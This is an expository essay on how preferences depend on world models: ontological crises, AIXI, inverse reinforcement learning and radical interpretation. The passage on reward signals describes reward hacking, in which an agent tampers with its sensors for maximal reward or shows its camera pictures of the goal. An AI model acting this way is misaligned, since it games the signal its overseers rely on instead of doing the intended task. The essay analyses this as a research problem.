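# Translating preferences between agents with different models of the world

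## What it means for preferences to depend on a model of the world

People and machines that pursue goals use a model, a representation of what the world contains and what their actions will do. Their preferences are about the things in that model. When two agents model the world differently, or when one agent replaces its model with a better one, it can become unclear what a preference refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a classical model of physics that wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to define in classical terms, since temperature depends on how the atoms in the region move. If the agent's model is replaced with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, the agent may have no way to evaluate the goal. Physicists do have a quantum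 account of temperature, but the goal as written contains no instruction to use it.

De Blanc, writing from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called this situation, in which an agent's goal is defined in a model the agent has come to reject, an ontological crisis. He thanks Roko Mijic for discussions in 2009, so the idea is at least slightly older than its first formal treatment. Later writers developed it in two ways. *Ontological crisis in humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks whether people face the same problem, given that physics has no obvious place for selves or pains. *Ontology identification*, an undated tutorial, treats it as the engineering problem of how to load a goal into an AI system whose representation of the world will change in ways its builders cannot foresee. The tutorial also describes an ancient version of the problem, in which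 a person hears from Democritus that in reality there are only atoms and the void, and then wonders where love fits in.

### Preferences, utilities and models

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to show how such comparisons can be turned into numbers. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

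A utility function is an assignment of numbers that represents an agent's preferences in this way, including its preferences over gambles. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff describes the same traveller, and in general $u$ and $a \cdot u + b$ represent the same preferences for any positive $a$. We therefore cannot tell from two people's utility functions alone which of them wants a thing more. That old problem is about the size of the numbers, whereas the temperature agent's problem is that the things it assigned numbers to are gone.

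An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. A dry walk without the umbrella is worth 1 to her, a walk with it is worth 0.7 in any weather, and getting soaked is worth 0. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 and is the better choice. At a 50 per cent chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it at home falls to 0.5, so she should take it.

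John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a related result in 1954 for agents who have to supply their own probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes a fixed set of outcomes, and Savage's also assumes a fixed set of states of the world. The translation problem arises when these sets are replaced, a case neither theorem covers.

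The state space is the set of all the ways the world could be, according to one world model. For the walker with the umbrella, it has two members, rain and no rain. A world model is an agent's representation of how the world is and how it changes, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A cook who expects the onions to burn if she answers the door is using one. A model's ontology is the set of things, states and distinctions it contains, so a small child's ontology of the night sky may have stars and a moon but no planets. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" more or less interchangeably. The distinction is useful because two weather forecasters can share an ontology of fronts and pressure systems and still disagree about how fast a front is moving.

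Much of a model consists of latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers from observations but never observes directly. A teacher, for example, infers from test answers how well a pupil understands fractions. In the models in de Blanc's paper, the latent variable is a hidden state. On each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces what the agent's sensors register. The agent assigns utilities to these hidden states, which matters because two models can agree about every observation and still have quite different hidden states.

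One model is finer than another if it splits a single state of the other into several, and the other is then coarser. The walker's single state "rain" covers what a gardener divides into drizzle and downpour. One agent can use both coarse and fine descriptions. In an example from *Ontology identification*, an AI system with limited computing power would reason about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats changes in the level of detail as one broad class within a family of problems that differ in difficulty and call for different methods. That division seems sensible, since going from classical to quantum physics is harder than going from "rain" to "drizzle or downpour". The quantum model does more than split the old states into smaller ones.

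### Different beliefs, different states, a changed model

Two agents can disagree about what to do even when their preferences need no translation. Suppose two walkers have the same utilities for staying dry, carrying an umbrella and getting soaked, but one thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 50 per cent. The first leaves the umbrella at home and the second carries one. Their beliefs differ but cover the same states, so each could interpret the other's utility function unchanged. If both came to trust the same forecast, they would act alike.

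The walker and the gardener, however, have no common list of states over which to hold beliefs. Suppose the gardener welcomes drizzle and dreads a downpour. If the walker asks her how good rain is, the question has no single answer in her terms, because it depends on which kind of rain and on how likely each kind is. Better forecasts would not give them a common list, so one list has to be related to the other before their preferences can be compared.

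An ontological crisis happens inside one agent. In de Blanc's notation, the agent has a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns a number to each state of its old ontology $O_0$, but it now believes that a new ontology $O_1$ is more accurate. $U$ is not defined on the states of $O_1$. The mathematics would be much the same if we treated the earlier and later selves as two agents with different sets of states. But the agent has to act while $U$ is still undefined there, and it can no longer ask its earlier self questions.

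De Blanc argues for letting an agent change its ontology because an agent with a fixed one is not very powerful. Programmers can write utilities by hand only over a model they understand, and a capable agent may eventually learn from experience a model they don't. The natural design therefore starts the agent with a model its programmers understand and a goal defined in that model, then lets the model improve, which leads to the crisis.

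If an agent's model of the world changes and nobody translates its preferences into the new model, the result depends on how the agent is built. *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made of everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was designed for.

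*Ontology identification* gives a stranger example, an agent that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. If it sees evidence for quantum physics, its simplest remaining hypothesis is probably that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make more diamond in the imagined universe around that computer.

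Giving the agent a wider range of hypotheses does not help if its utility function returns 0 for every hypothesis without carbon atoms. The agent will then disregard almost everything it believes probable and act on the few remote possibilities in which basic carbon exists after all. These are thought experiments about idealised machines that nobody has built, but they make it hard to assume that an agent in a crisis will stop or act sensibly.

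The line between an ordinary change of belief and a change of ontology is less sharp than the examples suggest. De Blanc raises the possibility of erasing it by replacing the agent's two models with one large model that contains the states of both, and assigning utilities to only some of those states. The crisis then becomes the task of extending a partial utility function to the remaining states. This formulation is tidier, but it still requires some way to choose the missing utilities.

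### What one can ask of a translation

A translation carries a utility function from one state space to another, and de Blanc proposed a way to compute a translation from the structure of the two models. A translation is faithful if it preserves the agent's preferences, including those between gambles. Whether a faithful translation always exists is an open question. *Ontological crisis in humans* raises this doubt about human values. In everyday thinking, pain is something like a label attached to a person, and our preferences refer to that label. Physics instead describes particles with positions and velocities. The post suggests that there may be no principled way to translate our values because evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal. A commenter objected that the problem looks underdetermined instead, because too many solutions meet the requirements we can state.

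If the commenter is right, the worry shifts to whether the facts single out one translation. An agent that values diamond and knows nothing of neutrons treats all carbon as one category. Once it learns that an ordinary carbon nucleus has six protons and six neutrons, while carbon-14 has two more neutrons, it has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The agent may know that carbon-14 is heavier and forms the same chemical bonds, but no further measurement will settle whether to value it. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we ought to care about it. We could know everything about the chimpanzee's brain regions and cognitive abilities and still have to decide that.

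The comparison is persuasive about borderline cases, but it gives much less reason to think that every case is open, since any reasonable translation will count diamond made of ordinary carbon. The tutorial allows for this, and suggests that one might split the problem into a formal part, such as binding the goal to at least the ordinary isotope, and a part that requires a value judgement.

Even if a single correct translation exists, an observer outside the agent may be unable to find it. The companion page to the tutorial, also titled *Ontology identification*, describes a hypothetical program that predicts a camera's signal extremely well. The program may contain a detailed model of the world, down to its atoms, but there is no general rule for locating the number of diamonds in it. A programmer might show the system graphite and diamond and note which parts of the program respond, but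 if the system then revises its internal representation to save computation, the programmer has to start again. This can happen without any new discovery in physics, so both pages predict that builders of AI systems will meet the problem early.

### Preferences over sense data

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general intelligent agent, never has an ontological crisis, even though it constantly revises its world model. At each step, it acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its percepts, gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this weighted mixture of hypotheses as AIXI's world model. AIXI uses it to pick the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

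The formula for what AIXI maximises makes the reason plain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ under beliefs $\nu$ as, with $h_{1:t}$ here for the history of actions and percepts up to time $t$,

$$V_\nu^\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t \, r_t \, \nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight that makes distant rewards count for less, and $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ is the probability of the history if the agent follows the policy. No hidden state appears anywhere in this. A hypothesis may be full of atoms or of quantum fields, but all the formula takes from it is a probability for each history. Likewise, an agent that wanted only a certain reading on a thermometer could swap classical physics for quantum physics without losing its goal, because both models predict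 thermometer readings.

De Blanc considered this solution and rejected it. People who build an agent generally care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The proxy can be wrong, just as a thermometer can read 20 degrees in a freezing room. Worse, the signal comes from a system outside the agent's utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, illustrates the danger with a small grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the software can handle, roughly $10^{16}$. Going to that tile is rational for an agent that maximises reward. Asking for sense data that look more like the goal does not help either, because an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds can put them in front of its camera.

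De Blanc's argument is about what builders should want. An agent that cares only about its own percepts would still be coherent, and a thoroughgoing hedonist perhaps comes close to being one. But even for such an agent, the escape depends on the sensors staying the same. De Blanc assumes that they do, and lists agents with replaced sensors among the extensions he leaves to others. Another difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts only up to a point and then predict nothing, which can be read as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter show that giving AIXI a more general utility function requires choosing between these readings, and that the first also requires assigning a utility to histories that end early. Their generalised agent can have preferences over entire histories of actions and percepts, which allows many more utility functions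 than sums of reward, but it still cannot have preferences over the hidden states behind the percepts.

An alternative is to define utility over the agent's model of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Bill Hibbard with the argument that such an agent has no reason to deceive its own sensors, because tampering with a camera does not improve the state of the world as the agent models it. The paper's example is a chess player with utility 1 for states in which it has won and −1 for states in which it has lost. According to the paper, one could build this agent if one could determine the position on the board from the agent's representation of the state. This requires finding the chessboard in the agent's model, and finding it again each time the model changes.

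## Why choices alone do not separate what an agent wants from what it believes

When we worked out how much the traveller in the holiday example liked Bangkok, we set the odds of the lottery ourselves, so her choices reflected only her desires. When an observer simply watches an agent act, the agent relies on its own estimate of the odds, so its choices depend on its beliefs as well as its desires.

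### Two doors and a bet

Suppose there is tea behind one door and coffee behind another, and an agent opens the left door. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the tea being on the left. Opening the left door then has an expected utility of $p\,u(\text{tea}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{coffee})$, and opening the right door has $(1-p)\,u(\text{tea}) + p\,u(\text{coffee})$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

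$$EU(\text{left}) - EU(\text{right}) = (2p-1)\,\bigl(u(\text{tea}) - u(\text{coffee})\bigr).$$

If the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent, its choice shows that this product is positive. An observer who assumes that $p = 0.9$ will conclude that the agent likes tea better. But if the agent's $p$ is 0.1, the first factor is −0.8, so the second must be negative too, and the agent likes coffee better. Knowing for certain that the tea is on the left doesn't help the observer, because the agent acts on its own $p$.

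Measuring the strength of the preference doesn't help much either. Suppose we learn that the left door is worth 0.4 more to the agent than the right. The agent could prefer tea to coffee by 0.5 with $p = 0.9$, prefer tea by 1 with $p = 0.7$, or prefer coffee by 0.5 with $p = 0.1$.

One remedy is to open both doors and let the agent choose between cups it can see. If it takes the coffee, we can infer that its $p$ was below one half, provided it recognises the drinks and takes the one it wants. This works less well for states that we can't show to anyone, such as how an illness will turn out next year.

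Economists usually infer a person's beliefs from the bets she accepts, which works if a prize is worth the same to her whichever way things turn out. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example where this condition fails. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. Suppose it would be worth nine times as much. A bet that pays if he recovers is then worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to her, and a bet that pays the same sum if he stays paralysed is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She is indifferent between the two bets, so an observer who assumes money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of recovering. The example is adapted from one in letters between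 Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, in which Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better turned up.

Tsakas's solution is to infer her belief from bets on something else. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment can reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose they show that she thinks the placebo is 25 per cent likely if he recovers and 56.25 per cent likely if he doesn't. For these to average out to 50 per cent, she must give recovery in the trial a 20 per cent chance. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, her probability of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10 per cent. Since the placebo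 does nothing, this is the belief we wanted to find.

The method still assumes that she doesn't mind which treatment he had, and her choices can't confirm this. But the investigator can pick a trial, or some other proxy, for which the assumption is easy to believe. Some decision theorists think there was never a problem to solve, because any combination of beliefs and desires that predicts her choices is good enough. Tsakas replies that we often want beliefs for other purposes, as when an investor asks an expert where house prices are going. Anyone who wants to carry an agent's preferences into a new model also needs to know what the agent actually believes. If we wrongly credit the coffee drinker with a taste for tea, our mistake about its beliefs cancels our mistake about its tastes as long as it is choosing between the doors. But if we then correct its beliefs and keep the mistaken tastes,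 we bring it tea instead of coffee.

### Interpreting Karl

The wife and the investigator at least share a language, but philosophers have also considered an interpreter who can't rely on one. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what his parts are made of and what would have happened if things had been different. We know nothing yet about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle these other facts, to the extent that anything does. He was not proposing a practical method.

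He answers with six principles drawn from our common-sense understanding of people. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions maximize expected utility. If Karl opens the left door, this principle still allows the same two readings as before. The Principle of Charity is meant to help us choose between them by having us represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to.

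Lewis's version of charity allows for the life Karl has led. Our interpretation should attribute to Karl and us a common way of learning from experience, which would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and Karl's from his, and a common set of basic values behind his desires and ours. A cruder version would give Karl our own beliefs wherever possible. Suppose Karl has seen a sign reading "coffee" on the left door, and we know that the sign is wrong. Lewis's version makes him a coffee drinker who trusted the sign, which is surely a better reading than the cruder version's, that he is a tea drinker who knows where the tea is.

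Donald Davidson, who developed the idea of radical interpretation from the work of W. V. Quine, started from speech. His interpreter finds out which sentences Karl accepts as true, then works out meanings and beliefs together, aiming to make Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis thought this put too much weight on language and too little on what people do without speaking. Davidson later brought in choices too. In the later method, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, the interpreter watches which sentences an agent would rather have true, uses the pattern of these preferences to identify logical words such as "not both", and then applies Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to extract probabilities and utilities.

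Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the last step fails, for much the same reason that our observer at the doors failed. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences generally fix only the products of probability and utility. In their example, an agent named Karla considers two propositions, that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She may well be more confident of the second. But her preferences also fit a probability function that makes the first more probable, with the utilities adjusted to compensate.

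Savage's theory does yield a single probability function, but it requires preferences over acts that have the same consequence in every state. Even a weakened version needs some such acts. One would have to have the same result whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could perform such an act, or how an interpreter could observe a preference for it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also point out that the person building the model chooses Savage's states, which may not be the ones the agent has in mind. If the walker from the previous section divides the weather only into rain and no rain, a modeler who uses drizzle and downpour as states will attribute beliefs to her about a distinction she doesn't make.

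### Whose idea of the truth?

If three people with different beliefs and desires each interpret Karla charitably, they will probably reach three different interpretations. Lewis anticipated this objection. He answers the complaint that charity relies only on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

That is a fair answer to anyone who wants us to interpret from no standpoint at all, but it doesn't make our reading correct. The diamond-making agent, for example, takes evidence for quantum physics as a sign that it lives in a simulation. A crudely charitable interpreter would assume that it knows roughly what we know about physics, and would have to invent an odd desire to explain its behaviour. Lewis's refined version does better with ordinary mistakes, such as trusting a bad sign, but it does worse here because the agent doesn't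 learn from evidence the way we do.

Davidson also used charity to dispute the claim that different conceptual schemes can sort the same reality in different ways, as *A New Approach to Charity* recounts. If he was right, two agents' ontologies can never differ very much. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional doubts about whether the external world or other minds exist could not arise. Since they do arise, McGinn concluded that charity cannot be a requirement. The diamond agent illustrates the objection, since it is easy to describe a mind that is wrong about nearly everything around it.

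In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that his 1974 paper had stated the problem too individualistically, since it also matters what Karl's inner states do in others of his kind. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's mature theory combines principles of fit with principles of humanity. To fit, a system of beliefs and desires must match what the agent would do after any stream of evidence, and must change in the right way as evidence arrives. These requirements rule out far more interpretations than a single choice does, but Lewis still expected many to remain. The principles of humanity then favour the more reasonable ones. For instance, they count against attributing a basic craving for a saucer of mud, which would be unintelligible.

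Principles like these are good for interpreting people, but an interpreter who is reluctant to attribute a craving for mud to anyone will also be hard to persuade that an agent could want the universe turned into diamond. Lewis's "credo" was that if two perfect but different interpretations ever satisfied all the constraints, this would only prove that we had not found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect a future decision theory to supply the missing constraints.

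### Would simplicity help?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that it cannot do this just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with theories. The argument applies even to an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and what a human would do in every state, which is called the human's policy, $\pi$. The observer tries to split $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $f$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, including biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The split is compatible with the behaviour if $f(R) = \pi$.

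Every possible reward function is consistent with a human's observed policy $\pi$, because any of them can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Without further assumptions, an observer therefore can't rule out any account of what the human wants, and may serve the human badly by acting on the wrong one.

A preference for simplicity does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code are also enough to turn the policy into a trivial compatible pair. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a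 planner that chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the human does anyway and 0 for anything else, which implies that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. Both pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

There is also a mirror image of every sensible answer. Let $-f$ be the planner that does with any reward what $f$ would do with its negative, so that $(-f)(R) = f(-R)$. Then

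$$(-f)(-R) = f(R) = \pi.$$

A person who pursues a goal fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and pursues it correspondingly badly. The two descriptions differ by little more than a pair of minus signs, so neither is noticeably simpler. The two doors have the same symmetry, because the product doesn't change if we replace $p$ with $1-p$ and swap the utilities of tea and coffee.

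Armstrong and Mindermann offer a proof of the mirror result for any programming language in which operations like these take only short programs. They also conjecture that the reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the cheating ones. Their evidence is that our judgements about bias are very detailed. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for an item, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and even one person judges it differently on different occasions. The mirror result would hold even if the conjecture were false.

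The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must share some of these assumptions already. Even a modest assumption may rule out a lot. If we assume that agents usually take the drink they want when they can see both, we can rule out the mirror image of the tea drinker. The human and the observer in this result use the same set of states throughout, so a difference between their world models would make the observer's task even harder.

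### Are preferences facts?

A forum user called Veedrac replied that the result concerns mathematical functions, whereas people are physical objects. Even if simplicity does not separate the two mirrored pairs as functions, a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome may still be simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome with perfectly inverted skill.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answered that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He borrows from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it. People find one interpretation of each other natural because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. The same machinery once led people to explain lightning by an angry Thor. That explanation feels simpler than electromagnetism,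 but it is far more complex for anything without a human mind. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate us perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that we are fully rational.

In the comments under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an objector compares preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, and simplicity is no reason to favor either scale, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, the objector claims, there is an objective sense in which a person prefers a happy life to one of agony, however many functions might describe her. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in us, but that this doesn't bother him much because we can use our own empathy and reflection to define our preferences.

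The comparison with temperature works for the zero point and unit of a utility function, where the choice is as harmless as that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Davidson also used the comparison, to suggest that whatever interpretation leaves open is just as harmless. But the mirror image reverses the preference, so that someone who prefers tea is interpreted as preferring coffee. We can check which of two objects is hotter by putting them together and seeing which way heat flows. The objector needs something in people that plays the role of heat flow, and proposes felt emotional states.

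Armstrong's claim goes further than the theorem behind it. The theorem considers only a policy, whereas Lewis's interpreter also knows what is going on inside Karl. If some part of Karl's brain reliably tracks where the tea is, that is evidence about his beliefs beyond which door he opens. But we still need a reason to count that part as a belief. Lewis would appeal to common-sense psychology, which Armstrong worries an AI might not have. So there may well be a right answer about what Karl wants, given the human concept of wanting, but an observer without that concept would have no reason to look for it.

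### When an action means different things

So far, everyone has agreed about what the agent is doing, even if they disagree about why. In Savage's theory, an action is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Someone deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 has no such complete list, only a description of one thing that will become true. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, build a decision theory from descriptions like this. They write $do(\varphi)$ for the action of making the statement $\varphi$ true. Since many states may fit the statement, the agent fills in the rest with a selection function $c$, which picks the state closest to the current one in which $\varphi$ holds. The value of the action is then

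$$\sum_{\omega} \Pr(\omega)\, u\bigl(c(\omega, \varphi)\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the possible current states.

An observer now has three unknowns to separate: the agent's utilities, its beliefs about the present, and the state it imagines a policy would bring about. Suppose two officials both give a utility of 1 to a higher wage with no jobs lost, 0.6 to leaving things alone and 0.2 to a higher wage with many jobs lost. They also agree completely about the present state of the economy. The first official thinks the closest state with a $15 wage is otherwise just like today, so she votes for the increase. The second imagines firms replacing many workers with machines, so he votes against it. If the first official assumes that he understands the policy as she does, she will wrongly conclude that he cares less about low-paid workers.

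The officials disagree about what the policy would cause, so they differ in the part of their world models that covers how the world changes. One might call this an ordinary difference of belief, but the probabilities in the formula belong to the other part of those models and cover only how things stand before anyone acts.

Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that preferences which satisfy certain axioms always have a representation of this kind. They recover the selection function from indifference. For example, they treat tea as at least as close as coffee if an agent is indifferent between "bring tea or coffee" and "bring tea". They don't recover the agent's beliefs. They start with a single quantity for each combination of circumstances and action, choose any nonzero probabilities for the circumstances, and divide by them to get utilities. The observer at the two doors had the same freedom.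 The theorem also covers only one agent. Bjorndahl and Halpern leave for future work the case of two agents who share values and beliefs but not a selection function.

### Looking for preferences in a physical world

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a world in which nobody has pointed out the agents. His world is a generalised cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a few possible values and change together according to a fixed rule. An agent, if there is one, is just some pattern of cells, which he calls a structure. He asks how strongly we should believe that a structure $s$, existing at a given time, has a utility function $u$ over entire histories of this world, and he answers with Bayes' theorem:

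$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

$P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure if it wanted to maximise $u$. $P(u)$ favours utility functions that a short program can describe. The formula handles some awkward cases well. For example, nearly everything increases entropy, but we don't usually say that nearly everything wants to. Many structures would serve that goal about equally well, so each gets only a small share of the probability, and the goal explains none of them very well.

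Oesterheld agrees with Armstrong that a structure's "true intentions" do not really exist. He treats $u$ as the goal of an imaginary designer who chose the structure. He wants to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. To do this, he adds up the utilities of every structure that ever exists, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody could compute the sum, even for a small automaton, and he leaves both $P(u)$ and $P(s \mid u)$ to be specified more fully. Specifying $P(s \mid u)$ appears to require a settled theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have.

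Assuming a roughly rational designer is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it rules out the mirror image. But the formula has no separate term for what the structure believes. The utility functions are defined over histories of the world as the observer describes it, so the structure's mistakes about that world can only be represented in $P(s \mid u)$. Suppose the structure opens the left door because of a false sign and finds tea. Judged by this history alone, it looks like a tea drinker, but judged across many histories in which the signs are mostly right, it looks like a coffee drinker who was unlucky.

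## What goes wrong when an observer assumes its own world model

Oesterheld's formula describes a structure's goals in terms of the observer's world model, and inverse reinforcement learning usually does the same. The observer assumes that the agent distinguishes the same states and expects the same results from each action as the observer does. If either assumption is wrong, the observer may attribute to the agent preferences it doesn't have, an error we can call misidentification.

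Both assumptions enter through the standard model of choice. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), inverse reinforcement learning and a parallel tradition in economics describe a decision-maker in the same way. The agent favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

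$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability that the action leads to each next state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the value of being in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent planned with its own states and $T$, but an observer who doesn't know them will usually use its own instead.

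For a single choice between two options A and B, the formula reduces to the logit rule. If the agent picks A with probability $P$, then

$$u(A) - u(B) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

### Inventing a preference

Suppose a fruit picker does not distinguish green apples from red ones and takes whichever apple is nearest. An observer who does distinguish them sees him take a green apple and concludes that he prefers green ones. If the green tree is closer to the gate, he may come home with a green apple nine days out of ten. An observer who applies the logit rule and ignores distance will estimate his preference for green at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An observer who wants to help him may then walk past several good red apples to fetch him a green one.

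The observer's model is finer than the picker's, so the observer can describe his tastes correctly by giving red and green apples the same utility. It can get the evidence it needs by putting a red apple nearer and seeing whether he takes it.

However, even equal utilities don't distinguish a picker who has compared the colours and doesn't care from one who has never noticed them. If someone points the colours out to the second picker, he may find that he likes one better, just as the diamond-making agent had to decide about carbon-14 once it knew about neutrons.

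### Missing a preference

An observer whose model is coarser than the agent's can mistake strong preferences for indifference. Suppose the gardener works outside with probability 0.98 when it drizzles and 0.02 when it pours, but the walker's model contains only "rain". If drizzle and downpours are equally common, he sees her go out on half of all rainy days and infers that she is indifferent between working outside and staying in when it rains. Under the logit rule, her utility for working outside is actually $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9, higher than for staying in when it drizzles, and about 3.9 lower when it pours.

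The walker's estimate isn't even an average of the true figures. If drizzle makes up 70 per cent of rainy days, the gardener goes out on 69.2 per cent of rainy days, so the walker estimates a difference of 0.81, while the average of the true differences is 1.56. The estimate would also change if the gardener moved to a wetter town, even though her tastes stayed the same.

Watching her on more rainy days won't help the walker learn what she wants, because no assignment of utilities to the states in his model can represent it. If he is also estimating how random her choices are, he may decide that she is careless.

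A similar problem affects AI systems that learn from people's comparisons between pairs of options. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data. It proves that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others.

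This can give odd results. Suppose 60 per cent of days are drizzly and the rest have downpours. On drizzly days the gardener prefers weeding to reading and reading to housework. In a downpour she prefers reading to housework and housework to weeding. Weeding beats each of the other options 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Reading beats weeding only 40 per cent of the time but always beats housework, so its count is 0.7. The method therefore ranks reading above weeding, even though she prefers weeding to reading on most days. Removing housework from the list would reverse the order.

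Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a spread of utilities for each option. The walker could take a wide spread as a sign that he is missing something. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that this method still averages over the context separately for each option, so it doesn't keep track of which judgements came from the same person. The walker would learn that weeding is sometimes good and sometimes bad, but not that reading becomes the gardener's favourite on exactly the days when weeding is bad.

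### How much can a missing distinction cost?

The harm from this assumption depends on whether the agent cares about things the observer can't see. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyzes this for a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner. The teacher might be a human driver who notices what other drivers are doing, and the learner a car with only cameras and distance sensors.

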